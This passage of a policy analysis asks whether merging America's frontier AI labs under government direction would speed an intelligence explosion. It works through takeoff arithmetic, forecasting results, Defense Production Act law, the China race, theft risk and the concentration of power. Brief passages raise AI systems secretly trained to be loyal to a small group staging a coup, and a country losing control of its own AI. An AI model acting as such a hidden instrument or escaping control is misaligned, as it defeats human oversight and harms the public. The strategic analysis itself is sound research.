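A merger raises C and therefore multiplies the speed of research by M^λ, still about 1.6 in the example. The software advantage now lasts much longer. In the borderline case, r = 1, by the time the leader alone would have improved its software tenfold, the merged project has improved its own by 10^1.58, or 38-fold, and is 3.8 times ahead. By the time the leader would have reached a hundredfold improvement, the project is about 14 times ahead. The advantage grows even faster if r is above 1. If r is below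 1, it levels off, though at a higher value than when humans did the research.

However, a merger cannot turn a fizzle into an explosion in this equation, because C does not affect whether λ is greater than β. That depends on how AI research works, and recent growth rates do not settle it. With research input growing fourfold a year, algorithmic progress of 3.2-fold, sixfold or tenfold a year gives an r (λ/β) of 0.84, 1.29 or 1.66, respectively.

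The need for experiments further raises the value of r required for progress to accelerate, because better software lets a project run more AI researchers but does not add chips for their experiments. If labour and experiment compute contribute equally to research, and R is C × S^0.5, r must exceed 2, and all three rates are below that.

The AI Futures Project's model includes this bottleneck. Further gains in automated coding matter less and less because an AI project runs short of compute for experiments. Fast takeoffs in the model usually depend on research taste, which lets a project learn more from each experiment. AI's taste must improve quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In some simulations it does not, and the project needs more compute to reach superintelligence. A merger that multiplied such a project's compute by 2.5 would save it about eight months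 of waiting for that compute.

### Merging before takeoff or during it

A merged project with AI researchers works M^λ times as fast, so the time it saves depends on how much of the takeoff remains. If M^λ is 1.58 and hardware is fixed, a takeoff that would have lasted 12 months takes 12 ÷ 1.58, or 7.6 months. The saving is smaller if hardware keeps growing, because the leader's own research would have sped up later even without the merger.

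| Remaining takeoff without a merger | Time saved with fixed hardware | Time saved if hardware quadruples every year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.2 months | 2.0 months |
| 12 months | 4.4 months | 3.5 months |
| 24 months | 8.8 months | 5.6 months |
| 36 months | 13 months | 6.7 months |

With fixed hardware, the time saved is also the longest the project could stop research completely without finishing later than it would have without the merger. A merger that stops research for two months saves time overall only if more than five and a half months of takeoff remain. If it stops research for six months, more than 16 months must remain.

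In 2025, Lifland, one of the AI Futures Model's builders, gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow an Automated Coder within a year and a 60% chance that it would do so within three. Given those odds, a merger that caused a six-month standstill at the start of takeoff might well lose more time than it saved.

A proposal to slow AI down provides a check on these figures. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that limiting research on AI capabilities to 15% of each company's compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. In the paper's example, a company currently uses 64% of its compute for such research, so the limit would cut that compute by more than three quarters. With λ at 0.5, research would run at 48% of its normal speed. A year's delay then implies that, without the limit, the explosion would have come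 about 11 months after January 2027. A merger that raised research compute 2.5-fold would have brought it forward by about four months. The calculation ignores hardware growth, and the 64% is only an example, but the result is close to the table's figure for a 12-month takeoff.

Merging a year before AI takes over research would bring that moment forward by about five months, if all the staff joined and training runs grew with the project. The project would then keep its extra compute during the takeoff. It would also have time to move software and settle disputes while a month's delay meant less lost progress. But human researchers would still be doing much of the work, so departures would hurt more, and the project could not yet rely on AI to translate code or run unfamiliar chips.

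There may be little time left to merge early. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. METR's figures implied that AI was speeding up research five months ahead of the schedule in AI 2027. If the 2027 forecast is right, even labs that agreed to merge early that year could still be in the middle of a six-month integration when AI took over the research.

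ronbodkin's model leaves more time. It has AI that outperforms top human experts arriving in February 2029, because AI is slow to learn whether a result that looks good in tests will be valuable in practice. When ronbodkin lets AI learn this as quickly as the AI Futures Model assumes, the date moves to June 2027. That single assumption changes the date by 20 months, several times as much as a 2.5-fold merger would.

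## Forecasts and legal analysis of whether a merger would happen

A merger can speed up a takeoff only if a government arranges it in time. In 2025, six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy spent three hours online estimating how likely the US government was to lead the project that first builds AI capable of greatly speeding up AI research. Their average estimate was 34%, according to *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*. More than half of that 34% was for projects involving only one lab.

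### The question and the method

The organisers asked about an AI system that makes research on algorithms ten times as fast. An ideal test would give some research teams ten weeks without any AI released after 2022 and others one week with the new system. Judges would then compare the results without knowing which teams had used it. Participants had to assume that such a system appears first in the United States, by the end of 2035.

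A project counted as government-led only if the government both decided when to start and stop developing the model and acquired the finished model to use as it wished. A project would not count if the president could halt a company's training run but the company kept the model, or if the government obtained the model only after a company had built it.

The organisers used the IDEA procedure (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Participants made their own forecasts, read the others' pseudonymous forecasts and reasons, looked at historical data, held a discussion and forecast again. The organisers then averaged the results without asking anyone to agree. The professional forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%.

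Participants also gave a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer an ideal forecaster would give with all the available information. On average, this range ran from 11% to 61%.

### Why 34% is not the probability of a merger

The participants divided their forecasts among five forms of government-led project.

| Form of project | Probability | Combines rival labs? |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium of two or more labs | 14% | Yes, perhaps loosely |
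| One private lab under a voluntary contract | 9% | No |
| One government lab throughout | 4% | No |
| One private lab that the government takes over partway | 4% | No |
| One private lab under legal compulsion | 3% | No |

In every form except the consortium, the government works with only one lab, so M stays at 1 unless the government also gets chips for that lab from elsewhere.

Even 14% is probably too high for a merger that would give an M of 2.5 or more. Two labs were enough to count as a consortium, and either could belong to the government. They had to work on one centralised project but did not have to contribute most of their chips to it. If half of such consortia pooled most of their members' compute, which is only a guess, the probability would be 7%.

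However, the question leaves out some mergers. The government might combine the labs after one of them has built the system, or a merged project might lose the race to an outsider. A single contractor could also absorb part of its rivals' strength, and one participant expected talent from other companies to move to whichever lab won the contract.

Four participants favoured a consortium because the government would not want to pick a winner. One also cited OpenAI's "merge and assist" clause, a promise in its charter to stop competing with a safety-minded project that comes close to artificial general intelligence first. Others doubted that rival companies could work together, or that the current administration would want to organise them.

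Participants who doubted that the government would lead at all often cited a lack of time. Four thought the system might arrive within several years, before a slow-moving government could set up a project. That argument is stronger now that Lifland and colleagues expect AI to become able to take over research in 2027.

Participants gave a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control the first project if the government led it. One warned that such control could exclude foreign nationals, who make up much of the staff at the leading labs. Excluding them would reduce the project's staff even if nobody resigned.

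### Historical comparisons and other forecasts

The organisers collected 35 American innovations and worked out how often the government had led the project that produced them.

| Type of innovation | Share led by the government |
|---|---|
| Megaprojects costing over 0.1% of GDP | 78% |
| Ambitious science and engineering projects | 63% |
| Technologies with both civilian and harmful uses | 57% |
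| General-purpose technologies | 40% |
| Earlier AI breakthroughs | 23% |

A simple statistical model that weighted all five types equally estimated a 59% probability of a government-led AI project, with a 90% range of 21% to 88%. Eight of the eleven participants raised their forecasts after seeing the data, but their average stayed well below 59%.

The forecasters were probably right not to give a higher probability. The 23% for earlier AI breakthroughs seems a better guide than the 78% for megaprojects. Frontier AI is certainly large enough to be a megaproject, since OpenAI alone planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026 and the threshold of 0.1% of US GDP is about $30 billion. But governments often lead megaprojects because no one else can pay for them, and private companies are already paying for frontier AI. None of the 35 cases involved nationalising a private project partway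 through.

The forecasting website Metaculus gave only a 13% probability that a "government project" would develop "transformative AI". Its question used different terms and a less strict definition, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

In February 2026, prediction markets gave a 23% chance that the government would use the Defense Production Act (DPA) against Anthropic and a 16% chance that it would declare the company a supply-chain risk, according to thezvi in *Anthropic and the Department of War*. The government made that declaration within days.

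The panel had only eleven members, so if one had answered 70% instead of 15%, the average would have risen by five percentage points. The organisers invited 26 people, partly through their own networks, and those who accepted may have had unusual views. The organisers cited research suggesting that a larger group would have added little accuracy, but there is little evidence that such methods work for forecasts a decade ahead. The discussion barely changed participants' views, and their initial forecasts accounted for 90% of the variation in the final ones.

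### What the Defense Production Act allows

If the labs refused to merge, the government could try to compel them under the Defense Production Act (DPA). In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes the act's well-established power to put government orders first from its largely untested powers to force companies to accept contracts and to allocate resources.

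Agencies regularly use priority orders, including for software and IT services. A company that receives one must fill it before its other orders. These orders could cover a lot of AI compute, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. If the government ordered computing time for a national project from Microsoft or Amazon, which already sell it, the order would take priority over their contracts with the labs, and the project would get the compute without a merger.

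An order large enough to take most of the labs' compute would be much harder to defend. Before using these powers, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must also find that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting the civilian market.

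The Act's allocation power goes further, letting the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions seem necessary for national defense. Data centres seem to count as facilities. The government used this power in the Korean War to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian producers. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces whom Rozenshtein cites, found that presidents have barely used it since.

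The Act no longer allows the government to take ownership of property, because Congress let its requisition power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. But M depends on who can use the chips, so an allocation order would serve the project just as well as ownership would, if the courts upheld it. They might not, because the Supreme Court has become sceptical of executive claims to vast powers under ambiguous laws, and it struck down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs on those grounds.

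The government would find it harder to use the Defense Production Act to obtain labs' trade secrets than their chips. Labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their best models, but not the weights or training methods. Under current rules, a company can normally refuse an order for something it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Some agencies believe they can force companies to make new products, but Baker argues that Congress would have to grant this power clearly and has not done so. President Biden used the Act to make labs report on their training and safety tests, but they had to report only to the government, not to rival labs.

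The Act's surviving powers are directed at companies and offer no obvious way to make a researcher work for the project. One comment at the workshop was that nationalisation could backfire if many employees resigned in protest, and another was that staff who did not want to work for the government might move to another company or a foreign competitor.

A merger under the DPA would therefore be more likely to get the labs' chips than their people. Without the people, even 2.5 times the compute might speed up research only slightly at first, or not at all.

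The government might get more by threatening an order than by issuing one. Baker points out that a company may agree to a deal just because the government has a power it could use. In the AI 2027 scenario, rival executives also accept a deal under the Defense Production Act without going to court.

### Whether the Act is in force

The DPA is almost certainly in force, but probably only until 11 December 2026. Most of its powers were due to expire on 30 September. In August, a Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) draft of a temporary budget law included an extension of the Act, alongside other extensions to 11 December. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported that the law took effect in early September and funds the government until 11 December. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* reported that the administration was still using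 DPA money in October.

Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times but let it lapse in October and November 2025. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts during a lapse, although work under existing ones continues. A lapse when the government wanted to force a merger could delay it by a month or two.

The next renewal may change the Act's terms. In April, the House Financial Services Committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend the Act to September 2031 and restrict priority orders and allocation to national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. That restriction would do little to restrain a determined president, who can declare a national emergency without asking Congress first.

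A time limit could matter more. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would stop the president from controlling the civilian distribution of any material for more than a year, with an extension of up to 180 days. If that covered AI chips, a merged project might have to return its rivals' compute after about 18 months, possibly during a takeoff. Palmer's (2026) competing *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* would extend the Act to 2031 without changing its powers.

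### Compensation and antitrust law

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) proposes in its subtitle to give the owners of AI companies "$20 and bus fare", which no court would accept as fair value. Investors valued Anthropic alone at $900 billion in June 2026, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Buying it at that price would cost as much as three and a half years of a programme on the scale of Apollo.

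Renting the chips would be cheaper. SpaceX charges Google $920 million a month for about 280,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly $39,000 a year for each. At that price, the 4.4 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI's four rivals had at the end of 2025 would cost:

4.4 million × $39,000 = $172 billion a year

That is between the peak annual costs of the Manhattan Project and Apollo, scaled to today's GDP. It is also far more than the $30.4 billion in DPA funding that the Defense Department requested for 2027, most of it for chemicals, minerals and munitions.

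The government might also owe the labs compensation for lost customers. During the Second World War, the Army took over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha, which then could not serve its ordinary customers. The Supreme Court ruled in 1949 that the owner could claim compensation for the lost business as well as the rent. An AI lab whose customers left for a competitor could make a similar argument.

In a voluntary merger, the owners would negotiate a price and would need antitrust clearance. The Clayton Act forbids mergers that may substantially reduce competition, and combining the country's leading AI developers would be hard to defend under it. An administration that wanted the merger could tell the Justice Department not to oppose it. State attorneys general and other companies could still sue, so the labs might insist that Congress pass an exemption.

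A consortium would be legally easier to form than a merger. The Defense Production Act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies and gives participants a defense against antitrust claims for actions taken under them. The president must first find that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". Trump made such a finding in June 2026 for munitions and supply chains, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. A similar finding for AI could let labs share chips or research while remaining separate companies.

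### One project or many small measures

Aschenbrenner expected the leading labs to join a government project by 2027 or 2028. Cheng and Katzke argued in 2024 that the United States was more likely to take control gradually, a process they called soft nationalisation. The government might place officials inside labs, require security clearances, license large training runs or take seats on company boards. It would combine these measures as its concerns grew and take full ownership only as a last resort.

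Several of their reasons apply to a merger. Some of the leading labs belong to companies worth more than $1 trillion, which have built their long-term plans around AI and would fight to keep it. American policymakers also tend to believe that the country leads because its companies compete. And if officials mainly want to prevent theft or control military uses, they can impose rules on the five labs without merging them.

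Aschenbrenner doubted that such rules would be enough. He expected model weights and training methods to become such important military secrets that the government could not leave them with ordinary companies. The disagreement is partly about how secure a private lab can be and partly about how frightened the government will become.

Whether a merger happens also depends on timing. If AI that alarms politicians arrives several years before AI that can do its own research, the government has time to gather the country's compute. If the two arrive together, officials may have to work with whichever lab is ahead. One workshop participant said that a tenfold increase in research speed might not attract the government's attention.

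Gradual government control could still end in a merger. Cheng and Katzke's list of possible measures includes a government body that allocates compute and a single agency that takes over the main AI teams. A government that gave one lab priority for new chips and later moved older chips there could reach a high M without announcing a merger. Most of the milder measures on the list would leave M at 1.

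### What happened in 2026

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until that Friday to let the military use its Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth threatened either to compel the company under the Defense Production Act (DPA) or to declare it a supply-chain risk. Platformer's *The authoritarian AI crisis has arrived* pointed out that the first threat implied the military could not do without Claude, while the second implied that Claude was too dangerous to buy.

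By Friday the administration had apparently dropped the DPA threat and chosen the designation, giving the military six months to stop using Anthropic's services, Lawfare reported. The threat had already eroded some political support. Senator Elizabeth Warren warned that using the Act against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

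In August, a federal court in California found that one version of the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, and that ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Neither court ruled on the DPA, so these decisions don't settle whether a president could use it to reassign a lab's compute.

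The dispute gives some support to both predictions. It showed that the government was willing to threaten to compel a leading lab and to act within days, which makes Aschenbrenner's project seem less far-fetched. But the government wanted different terms for one product, and it never needed to combine Anthropic with another lab. Google, OpenAI and xAI had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms, so the government also had other suppliers.

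Events later in the year fit Cheng and Katzke's account better. In June Trump signed an order setting up voluntary government testing of frontier models. Transformer reported that senior officials had discussed taking stakes in AI companies, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested that the company could give the government shares. The National Security Agency was reportedly using an Anthropic model for cyber operations, possibly with several of the company's staff working there. These measures bring the government closer to the labs but leave the labs separate from one another.

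Congress considered stronger measures. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would take 50% of major AI companies' stock as a tax and put the shares in a public fund. The fund would own half of several rivals and might be able to push them to merge, but the bill's stated purpose was to create a sovereign wealth fund. A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan is much closer to ordinary regulation and would require frontier developers to hire licensed outside auditors.

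Aschenbrenner's deadline is still up to two years away, and a war or a sudden Chinese lead could change what is politically possible. Still, the dispute with Anthropic may have made a complete merger harder to negotiate. If the other four labs had merged without Anthropic at the end of 2025, M would have been (6.127 − 1.190) ÷ 1.743, or 2.8 instead of 3.5. At fourfold annual growth, the gain would have been nine months instead of eleven.

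## Arguments about whether a merger would widen the lead over China

America's best AI models were at least several months ahead of China's in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026). Kyle Chan gave a similar estimate in testimony to a House committee in April. Lengthening this lead is one of the main reasons for wanting a merger.

In a note for Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson set out the argument that pooling compute would speed up the US project and widen its lead over China. If this is right, the project could then go slowly between human-level AI and superintelligence, when AI could first threaten humanity's survival and safety research is most valuable.

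Each step of the argument depends on a condition that may not hold. Pooling compute speeds up the project only if the gain outweighs the delay caused by merging, which for an M of 2.5 must be less than about eight months. The lead grows only if China doesn't make up the difference by merging its own labs, stealing American models or obstructing the project. And a longer lead makes AI safer only if it leaves enough time for useful safety work and the people in charge agree to slow down.

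### If China merges its labs too

Suppose the leading American lab has 20 units of compute, and its rivals have another 30 that a merged project could use. China has 10 units, already in one project. An American merger would raise the compute ratio between the two countries' largest projects from 2 (20 ÷ 10) to 5 (50 ÷ 10).

If several Chinese labs share the 10 units and the largest has 5, the ratio starts at 4. When both countries merge their labs, it rises only to 5. In general:

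ratio after = ratio before × (American M ÷ Chinese M)

The last column of the table converts the change into time, assuming that compute quadruples every year in both countries.

| China before the merger | Who merges | Ratio before | Ratio after | Change in the American lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One project with all 10 units | US | 2 | 5 | +8 months |
| Largest lab has 5 of 10 | US only | 4 | 10 | +8 months |
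| Largest lab has 5 of 10 | Both | 4 | 5 | +2 months |
| Largest lab has 2.5 of 10 | Both | 8 | 5 | −4 months |

If China also merged its labs, the American lead in compute would grow only if the American labs had been more divided than the Chinese ones. With an M of 3.5 for the five American labs and an illustrative M of 4 for China, the American lead would shrink by about a month.

China's small total stock of chips limits its response, though. Chan told Congress that Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Anthropic cites an estimate that if the United States tightened its restrictions, it would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Hadshar and Davidson accept that a shortage of compute might keep China from matching an American merger, in which case the lead would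 grow.

The months in the table probably overstate the effect on AI models. At these growth rates, China would need a year to make up a fourfold advantage in compute, yet its models trail by less than that. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to smuggled chips, data centres that Chinese companies rent abroad, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* emphasises how well Chinese labs use limited hardware. If a merged American project kept its best models to itself, they would be harder to distill, but nobody outside the project could use them.

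### Whether China would respond

Hadshar and Davidson think that an American merger might prompt a Chinese one and that China might centralise faster and more efficiently. The think tank SCSP (2025) gives this worry some support, judging that China's AI sector was behind in model performance but "more organized" in its ambition, adoption and infrastructure.

China can be organised in AI without racing to build superintelligence. Brookings describes Chinese developers as competing mainly on efficiency, wide adoption, and putting AI into physical products. When the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended its Manhattan Project-like programme in 2024, The Obsolete Newsletter, by a freelance journalist, called the evidence behind the recommendation "threadbare". If China is not yet racing, the greatest harm from an American merger could be that it persuades China to start.

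China could also try to hinder a US national project without merging its own labs. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that such a project would alarm other countries and that China might threaten to sabotage it. Hadshar and Davidson mention a blockade of Taiwan, which would sharply slow the project's growth by cutting off most of the world's supply of advanced chips.

How strongly China reacts may depend on how the United States presents the merger. Moving chips to a leading lab under ordinary contracts would attract less attention than a public programme to beat China to superintelligence. But the government would find it hard to keep the project quiet if it needed Congress to fund it or exempt it from antitrust law.

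### How long a lead would have to be

People who want to use a lead for safety work disagree about how much time they need. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner imagines officials deciding whether to delay a training run by three months because safety measurements look ambiguous. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn so much from today's models about what goes wrong.

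Nick Marsh's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* describes a strategy called Plan B, or "burn the lead". The United States would build a lead of at least a year, develop the most capable AI it could still control, and use the lead for automated research on alignment (making AI reliably do what its developers intend). In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead.

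As a rough calculation, suppose the United States starts with a six-month lead and months of compute growth translate directly into months of AI progress, which is a generous assumption. A merger with an M of 2.5 would extend the lead by eight months to 14, enough for Plan B. If disruption from the merger delayed American progress by six months, the lead would fall to eight. If China then merged its labs with an M of 2 and lost no time, it would gain six months and cut the American lead to two. If China's merger also set it back six months, the lead would stay at eight.

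A merger could therefore give the US enough time for a few pauses of several months, and in a good case for a year. Someone who shares Lifland's view would think an agreement with China necessary whether or not the American labs merged, so some of the disagreement over merging is about how hard alignment is.

### Theft

A lead disappears quickly if China steals the leader's model. Aschenbrenner thinks this risk alone justifies a government project, because he thinks only the government can provide the vetting, constant monitoring, secure workplaces and physical protection of data centres needed to prevent theft. Harris and Harris say China's Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier lab already. If so, however, a merged project would take in the spies along with the other staff unless it vetted everyone first.

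Having fewer targets helps. Suppose there are four labs, each with an independent 20% chance of losing its best model to China. The chance that at least one model is stolen is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. Stealing from any of them would be nearly as useful as stealing from the leader, because the best labs are only a few months apart. A single project would be safer if its chance of theft was below 59%.

Hadshar and Davidson reply that the government could secure several labs, or require them to secure themselves. If that cut each lab's chance of theft to 5%, the chance of a theft from at least one of them would be 19%. A single project might not be safer than that, because having all of America's best AI would attract earlier and more serious attacks. It would also have more staff and buildings to protect than any one lab. They think centralising is more likely to keep models away from weaker thieves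 than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have an even stronger motive.

These probabilities are invented, and the real ones may depend more on how soon the government acts than on how many labs it protects. Aschenbrenner wanted the national project to start a couple of years before the most dangerous period, to leave time for a crash security programme.

### Whether one project would slow down

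The strongest argument for a merger is that it would make pausing easier. Separate labs have a reason to keep going even when all of them would prefer to pause, since each fears that the others will continue. Aschenbrenner writes that America might want to "spend some of our lead" on safety, but that Western labs would have to coordinate to do it. He doubts that ordinary regulation could keep up with decisions that change every week. A single project could delay its next training run without a domestic rival overtaking it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* considers a national project very dangerous, but accepts that one could change course and work on the technology to enforce a worldwide halt.

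Hadshar and Davidson expect a smaller benefit, because teams inside one project can race each other and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition also helps safety in some ways, since companies examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. They concede that writing good regulation is hard and that they may be too optimistic about it.

They also point out that a government that merged the labs to beat China would find it politically harder to pause, even with a longer lead. The reaction to Amodei's September essay shows what such pressure might look like. Within days, Elliot Leavy (2026) attacked the proposal in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. That was one opinion article about a voluntary plan, and the head of a national project would face much more criticism. The AI Futures Project does not expect the winner of a race to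 have much of a lead or to slow down alone.

### Other ways to gain time

The government can restrain several companies at once without merging them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law that would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build its successor. Lifland estimates that such a rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These are median estimates from a model with wide uncertainty. America's present lead might be just long enough to absorb those delays, so a first slowdown does not require a merger.

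Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support. Merging the companies would remove that difficulty, though the merger would raise antitrust problems.

The United States could also lengthen its lead by slowing China. In the two-country example, cutting China's pooled compute from 10 units to 4 raises the ratio from 2 to 5, as the American merger does. Anthropic thinks that tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and would benefit from such controls, so its estimate deserves some caution. Still, controls leave the American labs as they are, and China can't undo their effect by reorganising its own labs.

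A stronger American position might make China more willing to agree to a slowdown. Marsh gives the example of a law that explicitly allows the government to consolidate compute. If talks failed, such a law would leave the United States better off and China worse off, so China would have more reason to negotiate. But the United States would have less reason to negotiate, and China might respond by preparing for conflict. Marsh is therefore wary of such policies and prefers preparing to verify an agreement.

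*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a US-led race to superintelligence would defeat itself, and contrasts such a race with joint international control that includes China. A country can also win the race and then lose control of its own AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says policymakers are less familiar with this danger than with the other risks of a race. A lead over China protects against this danger only if the leader uses the extra time for safety.

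### Concentration of power

Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that centralising would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. A single project would have no American rival with the expertise to notice and expose wrongdoing. It would have less reason to sell its best AI, so everyone else would have weaker tools. It would also be closer to the government than several companies could be. These conditions would make it easier for a small group to stage a coup, perhaps with AI systems it had secretly trained to be loyal.

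A well-designed project could reduce the danger. Its role might be limited to training and safety-testing models and sharing slightly weaker versions with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. The law could bar it from political lobbying or from investing in the media. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such limits would last, because a very powerful project could ignore them. A monopoly would also not need to sell good products to survive, as competing companies do, so it would sell them only as long as the policy required it.

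Aschenbrenner thinks private control is more dangerous than government control. He argues that a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the government. Courts, elections and military norms have restrained state power for centuries, he says, while the labs' special governance structures failed the first time they were tested. He adds that nobody tries to control the government's nuclear weapons by giving private companies nuclear arsenals. He also suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials. Ackerman distrusts the labs' owners for similar reasons.

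The comparison with nuclear weapons is incomplete because an arsenal still needs many people to operate it, some of whom can refuse, while AI could do much of that work itself. The constitutional checks that Aschenbrenner relies on have never had to restrain a government that needed so few people to carry out its orders.

Power may become concentrated even if the labs stay separate. According to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, OpenAI's chief executive told employees in October 2026 about three outcomes that the industry had discussed. In one, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs". If one private lab is going to pull that far ahead anyway, a merger would concentrate power less than it seems to.

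Hadshar and Davidson think the government could prevent a runaway leader. For example, they suggest making the leading company sell rivals the weights of models that used a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. If effective compute grows 24-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes ln 10 ÷ ln 24 = 0.72 years, so buyers would be about nine months behind. In a fast takeoff, nine months of ordinary growth could happen in weeks, and buyers would then be only weeks behind. But the leader would have to obey the rule just when its power was growing fastest, and Hadshar and Davidson see the same weakness in limits on a national project.

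Their conclusion also depends on how they rank the risks. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many others do. A reader who thinks it is 50% has more reason to accept a dangerous concentration of power in exchange for a pause, provided the merger would make a pause more likely. They say that they could easily be wrong, and that the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the choice between one project and several.

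### Pooling across countries

An international project could limit the power of any one government. William MacAskill outlines one in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). It is modelled on Intelsat, the organisation through which countries jointly ran communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and countries essential to making chips, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, which would hire one or more existing companies to build the AI.

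The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide most questions. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founder would have access to switches that could shut them all down.

Pooling existing chips across these countries would add little. If the partners added 10% of the world's compute, a generous guess, to America's 75%, the project would have 1.13 times as much compute (85 ÷ 75) as one that used every American chip. If compute grows fourfold a year, that gain equals about a month of growth. MacAskill wants the project to fund training runs three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, but most of that increase would have to come from new spending. The partners' main contribution would be their control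 over the equipment and materials that chip makers need.

The plan is meant to end the race by giving the project a monopoly, at least for a while. MacAskill thinks even being able to pause for a few months at a time could be extremely valuable. Countries that stopped training frontier models would get cheap access to the project's AI and a share of its equity, and countries that refused would lose AI-related trade. China would not be a founder, because MacAskill presumes the United States would object, but it could join later. If China stayed out and kept training, the race would continue, and the project would have to consult more governments before deciding whether to slow down.

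The AI Futures Project would instead end the race with a US-China slowdown deal. The deal, called Plan A in *AI 2040*, is meant to keep any single project from building an overwhelming lead. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes how each side could disable computing power built after the deal if the other side broke the agreement. In the scenario, the two governments reach the deal in 2029, two years after Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to take over AI research.
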